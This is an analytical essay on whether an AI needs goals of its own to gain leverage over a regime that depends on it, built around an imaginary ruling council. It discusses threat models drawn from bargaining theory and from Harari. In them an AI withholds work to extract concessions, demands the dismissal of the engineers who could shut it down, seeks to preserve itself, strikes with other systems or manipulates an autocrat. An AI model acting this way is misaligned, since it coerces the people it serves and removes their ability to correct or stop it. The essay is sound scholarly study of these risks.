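# Whether an AI must seek power to gain it over a regime that depends on it

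## What it means for a regime to depend on AI

A regime depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when its leaders would lose something important if the AI stopped working, even after switching to the best alternative. AI systems might one day do the work of police officers, soldiers and intelligence analysts, whose obedience rulers have so far had to win or compel. A government that replaced these people with AI would have less reason to fear a mutiny, but it might no longer be able to do without the AI. Writers disagree about whether the AI would then hold power over the government and whether it would need aims of its own to do so.

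The *faction* is the small group that rules a state or tries to, and the *ruler* is its head. *Enforcers* are the people or AI systems that carry out the faction's orders, by force or by administration.

### What human enforcers can refuse

No ruler can police a country alone. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *Reflections on Violence* (1969) that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. She distinguished power, which arises when people act together and always requires many people, from violence, which relies on instruments and can up to a point manage without many people. She observed that governments have nearly always had more firepower than their populations, but that this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. In the Hungarian Revolution, the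 weapons themselves changed hands within hours. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, developed the related idea that rulers rely on the cooperation of people in several "pillars of support", and that those people can withdraw it. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth discussed this idea in a Belfer Center interview.

They can withdraw it in different ways. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examined 40 episodes between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded a dictator's removal, the police could not contain it, and the dictator's survival came to depend on the army. In 15 of them the army declined to use large-scale force. Some armies stayed in their barracks, as East Germany's did in 1989, while others openly supported the crowd, as Tunisia's did in 2011. In six cases officers staged a coup. In the other 19 the army attacked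 the protesters, so citizens could not rely on the army to refuse. Even so, 12 of the 19 rulers whose armies obeyed lost office within a year, most often under pressure from inside their own coalition. Thirteen of the 15 rulers whose armies refused also lost office within a year, as did all six who faced a coup.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth tried to measure how much such refusals matter, using 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They counted security forces as defecting only when there was a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders, not when individual soldiers deserted. Among nonviolent campaigns, the odds of success rather than failure were about 46 times higher when security forces defected. But that estimate rests on 94 campaigns, and the data do not record the order of events. Stephan and Chenoweth therefore decline to treat the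 relationship as causal, since soldiers may well abandon a ruler who is already falling. Defections also occurred in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in some of the others, civilians and bureaucrats may have shifted their loyalty when the security forces did not. A ruler who worries about refusal therefore has to consider officials as well as soldiers.

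In October 2025, CAPSAT, an elite army unit in Madagascar, joined youth-led protests, exchanged fire with security forces trying to suppress them, and claimed control of all the country's armed forces, according to Castanet's *Madagascar's president says a coup is underway after soldiers joined anti-government demonstrations*. The same unit had played a pivotal part in the 2009 coup that first brought the president, Andry Rajoelina, to power.

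Enforcers can gain from their position without mutinying. Croissant and colleagues note that once protest has grown beyond what the police can handle, senior officers can demand political and economic concessions in return for defending the ruler. Arendt read Charles de Gaulle's conduct during the French student revolt of 1968 this way. He left Paris to see General Massu and other commanders and won their support with concessions, which he would not have needed to offer if orders had been enough.

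### Why a ruler would replace them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, describes two ways a human security apparatus restrains a government. If the government does too much harm to the apparatus, or to the part of the population it recruits from, the apparatus could overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole organisations can also use their discretion and refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, which a ruler may see as its main attraction.

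Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, if someone has succeeded in controlling them, would not form independent power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A regime may also want AI for more ordinary reasons. An AI system can analyse information around the clock and put a new regulation into effect almost at once, and over the long term it may cost less than a civil service. States that compete with each other are under further pressure to adopt AI, because a government that keeps people in its defence and administration may fall behind one that replaces them.

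*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, centres on loyalty. A ruler has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build an AI workforce to obey one person. After a coup, a ruler with such a workforce could replace even the supporters who helped carry it out. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, and it expects pressure to make them follow the law as well as their leaders. It also stressed that the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems available in April 2025.

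Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could change violence's dependence on organised support, because they might allow one man with a pushbutton to destroy whomever he pleased. But he would still rely on whatever makes the button work, so replacing the soldiers removes their power to refuse without making the ruler self-sufficient. It may also change how support fails. Human refusal tends to be partial. In Madagascar, for example, CAPSAT joined the protesters while other units were still fighting them. If one AI system performs every function, a single fault can affect all of them at once. Forethought raises this concern about governments that obtain all their AI from one provider.

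### An imaginary council

One invented case will help to distinguish the arguments. A council of nine people rules a country. Over ten years it has moved its police command, intelligence analysis and appointments onto one AI system. The system directs the patrols, most of which now consist of drones and robots. It reads the intelligence, ranks threats and drafts lists of people to arrest. It also proposes candidates for each post that a person still holds, from provincial governor to judge. The council has dismissed the commanders, analysts and personnel officers who used to do this work and closed the academies that trained them. A small team of engineers maintains the system.

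Formally, the council has given up no power. It can reject any recommendation, ask for another list of candidates or order the engineers to shut the system down. The example leaves open whether the system has aims of its own, because the dispute depends on the answer.

No regime depends on AI today. States that use AI for security use it mainly to help human police, soldiers and censors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes facial recognition in the Moscow subway, AI street cameras in Iran that detect women who break the dress code, and a Chinese registry in which large online platforms must file details of their recommendation algorithms. Anastasopoulos and Lian judge AI to be good at identifying known people in controlled settings, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human review, but much less reliable at finding unknown opponents in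 a whole population. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will catch most of them but also flag thousands of innocent people. China's pandemic Health Code came closer to automatic rule, since a red status could confine people to their homes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. People could still intervene, and in Henan province in 2022 local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. In Iran, cameras did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Forethought wrote in 2025 that developers design military AI only to follow instructions, and that human operators remain responsible for keeping its use legal. Anastasopoulos and Lian concentrate on policing and censorship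 in autocracies, so it is less clear from their work how much states use AI in ordinary administration.

### Needing, extracting and determining

Three claims about the council could each be true without the others: that it needs the AI, that the AI can extract something from it, and that the AI's outputs determine what it does. These claims are easy to confuse, and with human enforcers all three were usually true together. A ruler needed his generals, they could ask for concessions, and their judgement in the street decided which orders were carried out.

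A regime's need for AI is a matter of degree. *Dependence* is the loss that a faction would suffer if the AI stopped working, given its best alternative. A party's *fallback* is what it can still obtain if cooperation ends. Suppose the council values a working security service at 100 on an arbitrary scale. In the first year of automation, it could recall its old officers and have a service worth 80, so its dependence is 20. Ten years later, the officers have retired and the academies have closed. The fallback is now worth 10 and dependence has risen to 90, although the AI works no better than before. Much of the growth in dependence can come from the decay of the alternative. Regimes that rely on human soldiers also differ in their fallbacks. A junta with foreign troops at hand has a fallback if its own soldiers refuse orders. When young soldiers in Niger mutinied against the ruling junta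 in August 2026, Russian forces intervened, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026).

Extraction, by contrast, uses *leverage*, which is the ability to obtain concessions from a party because it depends on you. De Gaulle's generals had it. The council's AI would be using leverage if it held back the next threat assessment until the council granted it more computing capacity or dropped a plan to replace it. Such a demand seems to presuppose a *bargaining goal*, an aim of the AI's own for which it would withhold work, threaten or trade. The council would also fall quickly without electricity, but any demands would come from the people who operate the power grid, not from the grid itself. How much a party with leverage could obtain depends on what each side would lose if the relationship ended. This is the subject of the economic theory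 of hold-up, in which one partner exploits investments that the other cannot abandon without a large loss.

The AI's outputs could determine the council's decisions without anyone threatening the council or asking it for anything. Suppose a province needs a governor. The system scores 4,000 personnel files and sends up three names, and the council discusses them seriously and picks one. The council has made a real choice, but no member considered the 3,997 people the scoring excluded. After some years, most governors are people the scoring favours, and the system ranks threats partly from their reports. The closest precedent may be what Arendt called "rule by Nobody", a bureaucracy so intricate that no person can answer for what it does.

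An AI can have this kind of influence over a regime that does not depend on it heavily, since a council with a full human staff might follow the system's lists out of habit. A regime can also depend heavily on an AI without being influenced in this way. The council could be unable to police the country without the AI and still write every order itself, if it had another way to find out what was happening.

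A system can also be *misaligned*, meaning that what it pursues differs from what those it serves intend. The term is of little use without saying whose intentions are meant. Suppose the council wants quiet provinces and its engineers have trained the system to reduce the number of reported incidents. The system learns to favour governors who do not report them. (Anastasopoulos and Lian describe human officials who similarly suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability.) The system is then misaligned with the council's intentions, but it has no bargaining goal. It would not resist correction or trade its work for anything. Conversely, a system that did exactly what the council intended could still act against the wishes of everyone else in the country. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, for how far a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively,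 and apply it to states and economies as well as to AI. By their measure, the council's whole regime could be misaligned with its population even if the AI inside it followed the council faithfully.

### The question in dispute

The question is whether the council's dependence gives the AI power only if the AI has goals to bargain for, or whether recommendations, accumulated choices and defaults (options that take effect unless someone acts) would move control away from the council even if the AI had no such goals.

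One view is that an AI needs goals to have leverage over a regime, because without them it has no concession to seek and no reason to withhold its work. A second is that control shifts to the AI even if it has no goals, as rulers come to base their decisions on what it reports, ranks and leaves out. A third is that the leverage belongs to the people behind the AI, such as the engineers who maintain it or anyone its developers have made it loyal to. A fourth is that a regime's reliance on AI, even if nobody intended it to transfer power, increases what an AI with its own goals could later obtain.

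## The view that leverage requires an AI with goals

According to this view, a council can need its AI badly without the AI having any power over it, because an AI that wants nothing has no demands. The work of writers who define power by intention supports this argument, as does research by economists on how one business partner profits from another's need.

### Power as getting what one intends

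Bertrand Russell (1938), in *The Forms of Power*, defined power as the production of intended effects. He treated it as a quantity. If two people have similar desires and one achieves everything the other does and more, that person has more power. The comparison becomes rough when their successes differ in kind. If two artists both want to paint well and grow rich, and one only paints well while the other only grows rich, Russell saw no way to tell which has more power. An AI that wanted nothing could not be compared this way at all, because it would have no desires to measure its results against.

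The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in Saylor Academy's *Types of Power*, defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out its own will despite resistance. A later sociologist, Dennis Wrong, kept most of Russell's definition but limited it to effects on other people that are both intended and foreseen. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* explains that Wrong wanted to rule out accidental success. Suppose the council's AI gives low scores to candidates who have worked abroad, because few such people appear in its records of successful governors, and the foreign ministry loses influence as a result. By Wrong's definition, the AI has not exercised power over the ministry, since it neither intended nor foresaw the loss.

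If the council's engineers have trained the AI to reduce the number of reported incidents, then in a thin sense it intends to reduce them. But an AI can have a goal in this sense without withholding its work to gain resources. A chess program, for example, is designed to reach checkmate, but it does not stop playing in order to get a faster processor.

Two political theorists, Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, distinguish power from luck. Lukes and Haglund (2005) describe this view in *Power and Luck* in order to criticise it. Barry defines power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and luck as the probability of getting what one wants without trying. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Suppose the council buys more computing capacity every year for its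 own reasons. An AI that wanted more capacity would be lucky, but it would be powerful only if it could get the capacity when the council preferred to spend the money elsewhere. An AI that wanted nothing would be neither lucky nor powerful. Dowding also defines a narrower "social power", the ability to change another actor's incentives deliberately. This is close to what "leverage" means in the dispute about the council, since threats and offers both change what the other side stands to gain or lose.

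### How hold-up works

Definitions can settle only how to use a word, but the economics of hold-up gives the view a mechanism. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the owner's costs, since the press costs $1,500 a day to run and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would recover only $1,000 a day, and a second publisher at the same site would pay at most $3,500 a day.

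The first publisher can now demand a lower price. If it offers slightly more than $3,500, the owner does better to accept than to switch to the second publisher, but loses almost $2,000 a day compared with the original agreement. Without a second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day, which is the revenue minus the running costs and the value of the press elsewhere. Economists call this amount a quasi-rent. It exists because the owner has already spent money that a move would not recover. Klein later described it, in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), as the "hold-up" potential that firm-specific investments create, because such investments are worth most with one particular partner.

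The press owner can also exploit the publisher. If the publisher cannot quickly find another press, the owner can demand more than $5,500 by claiming breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove in court. He can even threaten to remove the press. This would be illegal, but Klein and colleagues consider the threat credible because even a short interruption would cost a newspaper a lot of money. They suggest this is also why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks, and a press anywhere in the United States can print it. Policing is more like newspaper publishing, because tonight's patrol plan is useless tomorrow.

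Klein and colleagues credit the economist Oliver Williamson with pathbreaking work on this problem. He wrote of "ex post small numbers opportunism", in which a party that had many possible partners before signing a contract has few afterwards, and those few can take advantage of it. The council has put itself in this position. Before it automated, it could choose among thousands of officers and perhaps several AI systems, but it has since dismissed the officers and closed the academies, leaving itself with one partner.

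Hold-up therefore requires an investment that one side cannot recover, a poor fallback for that side, and a partner able to withhold what it supplies. It also requires that the partner want something. Economists seldom discuss this last condition because firms and workers always want money. In the printing example, the cost and location of the press create the whole opportunity for exploitation, but only the publisher and the owner can bargain or gain from it.

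The usual remedy is for one party to own both sides of the relationship, which economists call vertical integration. A newspaper that buys its press no longer has to fear the press owner, and a council that owned its AI outright would have less to fear from a supplier who could withhold it. But Klein and colleagues point out that owning a machine does not always end the problem. If only one employee knows how to maintain it, he can still cheat the firm, because the firm owns the machine but not his skill. The council would be in that firm's position if its AI had goals of its own, and in the newspaper's position if the AI had none.

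### The council's bargain in numbers

The imaginary council valued a working security service at 100. In its first year of automation, it could have recalled its old officers and had a service worth 80. In a later year, after dismissing those officers, it could still persuade some of them to return, but that fallback would be worth only 20. If cooperation with the AI ended then, the council would lose 80.

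Suppose first that the AI has goals and would get nothing if cooperation ended, so its fallback is 0. Together the two sides are 80 better off if they cooperate, and they have to divide that gain. If they split it equally, each receives its fallback plus half the gain, so the AI obtains concessions worth 40 and the council is left with 60. If the AI can make one final demand that the council must accept or refuse, it can ask for almost 80, because the council would still get slightly more than its fallback of 20.

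The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *V* be the value of the arrangement, *f* the council's fallback, *g* the AI's fallback and *b* the share of the gain that goes to the AI. The AI then obtains

*g* + *b*(*V* − *f* − *g*).

With *V* = 100, *f* = 20 and *g* = 0, a share of one half gives 40 and a share of one gives 80.

Now suppose the AI has no goals. The council would still lose 80 if the system stopped. But the AI makes no demand, so the council concedes nothing and keeps the 100, less the ordinary cost of running the system.

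| Council's fallback | Amount at stake | Concessions under an equal split | Concessions under a final demand | Concessions to an AI that wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (old staff available) | 20 | 10 | up to 20 | 0 |
| 20 (old staff dismissed) | 80 | 40 | up to 80 | 0 |

Dismissing the old staff raises the amount at stake from 20 to 80, which quadruples the concessions an AI with goals can obtain. An AI without goals does not bargain, so it obtains no concessions, but the dismissals still make a breakdown more damaging.

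This difference makes the view more than a matter of wording. Like any security service, one run by AI would have running costs, including electricity, spare parts and engineers. Those costs depend on what the machines consume, whereas a bargaining partner's demands depend on what the council would lose by refusing them. If the AI's requirements rose promptly after the council closed another academy, with no change in the AI's workload, the council would have reason to suspect that someone was bargaining.

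The fear of hold-up can itself be expensive. Klein and colleagues note that a publisher may keep standby presses that it would otherwise not need. Suppose the council could keep a small academy open at a cost of 10, which would raise its fallback from 20 to 60. Under an equal split, an AI with goals would then get 20, and the council would get 70 after paying for the academy, compared with 60 without it. If the AI wanted nothing, the academy would be useful only as insurance against breakdown.

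### What the numbers assume

The AI must be able to withhold its work, and the council must be unable to restore that work quickly. If the engineers could load last month's version of the system overnight, and that version made no demands, the council would lose one night's policing if the AI refused to work. The amount at stake in the bargain would then be far less than 80.

The threat must also be credible, and the larger figure depends heavily on this. An AI with a fallback of 0 would gain from accepting a concession worth 5, so a council that understood this might offer 5 and wait. To get almost 80, the AI would need to bind itself to refuse a smaller offer, or the council would have to believe that it was willing to lose everything. If the council could make the final offer, the AI might get very little. The equal split is a convenient assumption when the two sides have similar bargaining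 strength, but a council and its AI might not.

Both sides would also have to trust the deal. The council might doubt that the AI would return to full effort after receiving its concession, and the AI might expect the engineers to retrain it as soon as the crisis passed. The arithmetic also works as written only if the council loses as much from a concession as the AI gains. In practice, the AI might gain much more from some concessions than the council loses. For example, the AI might care a great deal about preserving its present version, while the council might hardly mind storing a copy.

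The example also assumes a single AI. If the council had a second, independent system that could run a service worth 70, the amount at stake with the first would fall to 30. The second system would protect the council as the second publisher protects the press owner, unless both systems refused to work at the same time.

These conditions limit how much an AI with goals could extract, but they give no leverage to an AI without goals, which would not use a credible threat even if it had one. The researcher Tom Davidson's claim that leaders would keep control unless the AI were misaligned fits this reasoning. AI models have made threats in some tests, so an AI that bargains is more than a logical possibility.

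### Goldstein's account of bargaining with AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies bargaining theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He calls the danger "a misalignment risk" because it arises from the conflict between the AI's goals and those of human beings. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, and vastly stronger ones because they would have no reason to bargain with people.

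Goldstein uses a model of war from political science in which two sides dispute a pot of resources. Fighting gives each side a chance of winning the pot but destroys part of it. Suppose each side has an even chance of victory and war would destroy 20 percent of the resources. Each can then expect 40 percent of the original pot from fighting, which is half of what remains. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 percent. War corresponds to the fallback in the council's example, and the resources that peace would save correspond to the 80 at stake there.

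Even when peace would save resources, two sides may go to war because they disagree about who would win. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common between people and AI, because developers find AI capabilities hard to measure and can't convert a multiple-choice test score into a chance of victory. Each side might also bluff. He adds that people who assume an AI will always be docile may overlook bargaining with it and put their own chance of victory at 100 percent. The council could make this mistake if it had thought of its AI as equipment for ten years. It might dismiss a serious demand as a malfunction and lose a service it could have kept by making a modest concession.

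Bargains can also fail because neither side can rely on the other to keep them. Goldstein stresses that AI systems may grow more capable over time, so an agreement that suits both sides this year may not suit the AI next year. People who foresee this have a reason to fight early. Some concessions make the problem worse because they change the balance of power. One of his examples is an off-switch, which weakens the AI if it agrees to have one and weakens people if they give it up. Suppose the council's AI asked for the dismissal of the engineers who could shut it down. If agreeing lowered the council's fallback from 20 to 5, the amount at stake in the next negotiation would be 95. The council might then reject a request that seemed minor on its own.

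Collective action could widen these conflicts. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might first learn to act together through small joint efforts, such as strikes at companies that employ them. If both of the council's systems went on strike, it would lose the protection it gets from having two.

He writes about war between AI and humanity, which would differ in many ways from a regime's relations with its own enforcers. The council's AI could do great damage by stopping work, even if it wasn't strong enough to win a war. Still, his proposals show why it matters in practice whether an AI has goals. He suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that trade makes peace more valuable to them, and perhaps letting them take part in democratic institutions. Such offers could change how an AI with goals behaves, but an AI without goals would have no reason to respond to them, and a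 council that feared its influence would need a different remedy.

### Power without intention

The main objection is that people can be subject to power that nobody intends to exercise. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined power without reference to will. He thought power belonged to relationships rather than to individuals, because a person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another.

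Emerson defined A's dependence on B by two things. It increases with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and it decreases as A finds other ways of reaching them. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. He then set the two equal:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

Emerson holds that A's power over B equals, and is based on, B's dependence on A. On this account, the council's AI gained power with every officer the council dismissed, whether or not it ever made a demand. Emerson advises the weaker party to care less about what the other side provides or to cultivate alternatives, which for the council would mean reopening the academies.

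But Emerson was writing about people and groups, and he assumed that both sides have goals. He described the power in his equation as a potential that becomes observable only if A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. The equation also gives an odd result for an AI that wants nothing. Such an AI has no goals for the council to help or hinder, so its dependence on the council is zero. The AI would then have a great deal of power over the council, and the council would have none over the AI, even if the council could switch it off at any moment and the AI would not object. By the same reasoning, a reservoir would have power over a city. This suggests that the equation measures how exposed the council is, and that this exposure gives the other side power only when someone there could take advantage of it.

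The sociologist Steven Lukes raises a different objection in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008), a published exchange with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. He argues that agents can have power they never exercise, and that their power can have effects they do not intend. For example, an official may harm tenants by failing to deal with a housing problem he has not noticed. Lukes counts him as powerful because he could have made a difference, and others can therefore hold him responsible. This is a serious difficulty for Russell and Wrong, because under their definitions the official's neglect would not count as power.

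Lukes's account helps the case against the goals view less than it seems to, because he still ties power to agents who could have acted otherwise and whom others can hold to account. He distinguishes their power from the structures that limit everyone's choices. In the council's case, the people who closed the academies and the engineers who chose the system's training data would meet his test. The AI would meet it only if it were an agent that people could reasonably hold responsible, and an AI without goals is unlikely to be one.

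Hayward goes further than Lukes. In many older American cities, poor people and members of racially oppressed groups cannot find decent housing, partly because of the combined effect of decisions by renters, buyers, lenders and planners, none of whom controls the result. Hayward and Lukes agree that this constrains freedom, but Hayward argues that the study of power should include it because people created it and could often change it. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), she objects that Lukes's sharp distinction between power and structural constraint leaves out many significant inequalities. Her position comes closest to saying that a council could be subject to power even if no one, human or machine, was exercising it.

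The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the most familiar large-scale case, in which business constrains governments without coordinated intent. According to *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom*, he argued that the privileged power of the corporation poses a problem for liberal market societies. Lukes and Haglund explain that businesses can constrain politicians without deliberately intervening in politics, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses conduct their ordinary affairs. Dowding would call capitalists in this position "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want without any effort. Lukes and Haglund reply that a pattern which recurs so reliably cannot be mere luck. They add that countries such as those of Scandinavia have chosen to distribute power differently, and that talk of luck hides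 these political choices.

### What remains after the word "power"

Supporters of the goals view can accept nearly all of Lindblom's case and still point out that firms want profits. A firm that expects a new tax to reduce its returns will invest less, and the government notices. Firms may not need to conspire or have a political aim to gain this leverage, but it does depend on their pursuit of profit, so business is not an example of leverage without goals.

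A similar constraint could arise even if the AI had no goals. Suppose the council wants to give the provinces more independence, including control of their own police records. The AI was trained on national records, and its threat assessments become much less reliable in the first two provinces to make the change. This worries the council, and it abandons the reform. Nobody threatened the council, and the AI did not prefer the old arrangement. The council's dependence on the AI still led it to give up a policy, much as a government might drop a tax for fear of losing investment.

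The reply is that a constraint is not an agent's power. A mountain range may force a government to reroute a road, but the government has not conceded anything to the mountains. Likewise, the council has run into a limitation of its equipment. Whether to call this the AI's power over the council is largely a question of wording. Hayward would be willing to call it power, Lukes would look for people who could have acted differently, and Russell would find no intended effect, but all three could agree about what happened to the reform. *Agency and structure* even calls the division between agents and structures false, and observes that writers on the power system tend to focus on structures while writers on powerful people focus on actors.

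Other parts of the dispute concern facts about the council, and a change of vocabulary would not settle them. One is how the obstacle behaves when the council tries to remove it. Dowding suggests that merely lucky actors cannot respond when someone challenges their interests, whereas powerful ones can. If the council quietly retrained its AI on provincial records, an AI without goals would not resist, and the council would need only time, money and competent engineers. An AI that wanted to preserve its position might delay the retraining or raise its cost, and the council would need to guard against that.

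The council may also not keep the full 100 when the AI wants nothing. The bargaining example assumes that the council knows what its security service is worth and would notice if the value fell. But if the council learns about conditions in the provinces mainly from the AI, it could go on valuing the service at 100 in a year when, with better information, it would value it at 60. The council would then be 40 worse off than it believed, even though the AI had demanded nothing and the council had conceded nothing. Hold-up theory explains how one party can extract concessions from another that depends on it, but not how the council could misjudge what it was getting.

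## The view that control shifts without any goal

Some writers think the main danger of a regime relying on AI is that its rulers could lose control over decisions without anyone demanding it, and might not notice. They argue that ordinary use of the system can cause this loss, even if the system has no aims and every official follows the rules.

### Advice, drafting and nominal sovereignty

Kulveit and colleagues make the most developed case for this view. Their thesis of *gradual disempowerment* traces the loss of human influence to incentives and does not require AI systems to make a coordinated bid for power. Each agency that adopts AI has good reasons to do so, and nobody has to intend the combined result.

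In government, they expect politicians to keep formally making decisions but to rely on AI for much of what they decide. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. AI systems would then put many of the laws into effect. People would still be sovereign in name, but they might find it hard to check what the systems were doing, because usefully reviewing one AI's decisions could require another AI's help.

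Suppose the council's interior minister wants to shorten the time that police can hold a suspect without charge. He asks the system what the law currently allows, and its summary leaves out an exception for minor offences. The system drafts an amendment and estimates its effect on crime. Once the council approves the amendment, the system updates the instructions for every police station. The minister has signed each document, but he never considered the exception because nothing he read mentioned it. Kulveit and colleagues add that laws drafted by AI could become so complex that people would need AI to understand them. The minister's successor would then find it even harder to read the statute without the system.

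Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns citizens. They compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can neglect its people because it doesn't need their taxes. In such a state, the ruler could easily gain the power that the public loses. They also write that high-level decisions might become disconnected even from politicians, but this needs a separate explanation, since a ruler can still give orders when citizens can't. They suggest that AI would come to supply the advice, wording and execution that turn a ruler's wish into a result. Each system could follow its own instructions correctly while the whole apparatus moved away from what people wanted, whether or not that counts as misalignment.

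### Harari's algorithmic takeover

The historian Yuval Noah Harari applies a similar idea to rulers in a conversation with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, which Barmé (2020) published in *Viral Alarm*. He imagines an algorithm that warns a prime minister of an imminent financial crisis and recommends a response. The algorithm can't explain its recommendation because no human brain could take in the data behind it. In practice the algorithm has made the decision, although the prime minister is still officially in charge.

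In his second example, Harari supposes that the Chinese Communist Party keeps the most senior appointments for itself, because they are too political, and lets an algorithm fill posts in local cities and branches. The algorithm follows all the party's members, 80 million by his count, and learns from the results of its choices. Soon nobody in the party understands why the algorithm promotes one person over another, but they trust it. If the Politburo, the party's top leadership, later decides that this has gone too far, Harari thinks it will be too late, because the algorithm will already have chosen everyone below them.

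Harari considers this "algorithmic takeover" far more likely than a robot rebellion, and easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy. Millions of people would have to trust the algorithm in a democracy, but a handful would be enough in a dictatorship, and they already accept that whoever collects all the information knows best. He argues that the only thing missing is enough trust from the people at the top.

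Trust alone would probably not be enough to give the algorithm control. The officials it selects are still people, with no obvious reason to be loyal to it. The Politburo could dismiss them, unless it had no other way to choose their replacements or could not bear the disruption. A small leadership can also withdraw its trust quickly, whereas in a democracy millions of people might have to change their minds.

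In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a later interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari gives a better reason for thinking dictatorships vulnerable, and it does not depend on the AI wanting anything. He explains that Soviet planners could not process all the information that reached the centre, and that AI might be able to. But AI still makes mistakes, and a centralised regime lacks the courts, free press and rival institutions that could find and correct them.

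Elsewhere in the interview, Harari warns dictators that AI could become a subordinate more powerful than they are. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He thinks an AI could easily learn to manipulate a paranoid autocrat. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he adds that an AI trying to gain power in a dictatorship would have to manipulate only one person. In the United States, it might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court and state governors even if it had learned to manipulate the president.

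An AI that manipulates a ruler to take power has a goal, so this warning belongs with the view that leverage requires an AI with aims of its own. A review of *Nexus* on barcelona.cat objects that Harari credits AI with agency and intent it does not have, because it depends on goals that people set. The objection is fair against the scheming subordinate. It is much weaker against the example of party appointments, because a scoring formula written by officials themselves could fill the lower ranks in the same way.

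### How recommendations narrow a choice

When the council's system reduces 4,000 personnel files to three names, it influences the appointment before the council meets. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence in human institutions as *agenda setting*, which is control over which options a group considers. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that controlling only a group's agenda appears to be enough, in some circumstances, to control its decision, although the limits of those circumstances were not yet known.

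Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyse an agency that proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no spending at all. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that level. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the agency, or *setter*, knows what the voters want and prefers to spend as much as possible. It therefore proposes the largest budget that at least half of the voters will accept in place of the fallback.

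Suppose the council is voting on a surveillance budget, and the member with the deciding vote would ideally spend 50. She dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal would leave last year's budget of 30 in place, she will accept anything up to 70, because 70 is as far from her ideal as 30 is. If rejection would shut the programme down, she will accept anything up to 100, so the setter can get a larger budget approved when the fallback is worse for her.

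Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, if replacing it is worthwhile. But a department that controls the proposal can get more money when the old bridge is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority will approve a budget that every voter would like to reduce.

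An AI without preferences would have no reason to push the surveillance budget up to 70 or 100. It might propose 58 because cities with similar records spent that amount. The council member would still accept, since she prefers 58 to 30. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter's preference determines which acceptable budget the voters get. If the setter were an AI without preferences, the training data, an old formula or a mistake would determine it.

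The two kinds of setter also respond differently when the fallback gets worse, which gives the council a way to tell them apart. If the fallback dropped from 30 to 0, a setter that wanted to maximise the budget would raise its proposal from 70 to 100, while an AI without preferences would still propose 58. But the council would then accept a mistaken proposal of 90, which it would have rejected with a fallback of 30. Dependence therefore increases the size of the errors that the council will let through, even if the AI makes no more of them than before.

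Unlike the voters, the council can ask for another proposal, though this may protect it less than it seems to. If the council rejects all three candidates for governor, the system will send the next three from the same ranking, and the council will still not see the applicant in 2,000th place. The council is also worse off because it relies on the AI to learn what will happen if it votes no, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters already know. If the system overestimates how much crime would follow a cut in surveillance, the council will approve a larger budget than it would with an accurate estimate.

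### Decisions that nobody reviews

Recommendations influence the decisions that rulers consider, but defaults also settle questions without a ruler considering them. In the conversation with Tang that Barmé published, Harari gives the example of a government form with boxes for "male" and "female". Someone filling it in on paper can tick both, but a computer form may not move to the next screen until the user ticks exactly one. The programmer who designed it may have made a political decision for a great many people without much thought. Tang adds that emoji of people used to look male by default, so anyone who wanted a female one had to take an extra step, even though nobody had prohibited that choice.

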